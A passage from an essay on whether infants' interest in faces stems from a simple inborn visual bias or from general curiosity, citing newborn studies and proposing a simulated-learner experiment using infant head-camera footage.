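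The bias can be very simple. For vision, a preference for dark areas in the upper part of a lighter shape may be enough, along with some sensitivity to the way animals move. The bias does not have to include the idea of a person, or even a complete face. Turati (2004), in *Why Faces Are Not Special to Newborns*, argues that general biases like these can lead, through experience, to brain processes that specialise in faces. This is compatible with Byrnes's view, since he expects inborn drives to rely on crude cues.

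The bias towards faces is also easy to override. Morton and Johnson report that newborns turned far more towards a checkerboard designed to be as visible as possible than towards a drawn face. An infant surrounded by checkerboards might therefore spend little time looking at faces. In an ordinary home, the bias only has to be stronger than the pull of less striking objects, such as curtains and furniture.

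All this suggests that the bias adds to curiosity instead of replacing it. The bias acts most clearly in the first weeks, when an infant knows too little to judge what will be worth learning. An infant cannot learn to recognise its mother, follow a gaze or understand a word through the bias alone, and needs a general ability to learn. By eight months at the latest, what the infant can learn affects how long it keeps watching.

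Human infants may not need the bias to become interested in people. Adults feed them, talk to them and lean over them for hours a day, so a curious infant without the bias might develop the same interest a little later. The artificial fish in their bare tank came to follow each other without a social bias.

Researchers could test this with recordings from cameras worn by infants. A simulated learner would choose which part of each image to examine. One version would follow learning progress alone, a second would follow only a bias towards top-heavy patterns with dark features, and a third would combine the two. If the first version came to look at faces and hands about as much as the third, an infant's surroundings would be enough to direct its curiosity towards people. If the first version looked mostly at other things, such as the pattern of a carpet, Byrnes would be right that curiosity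 needs something else to direct it towards people. The second version would show whether the bias alone can keep the learner looking at faces and hands.
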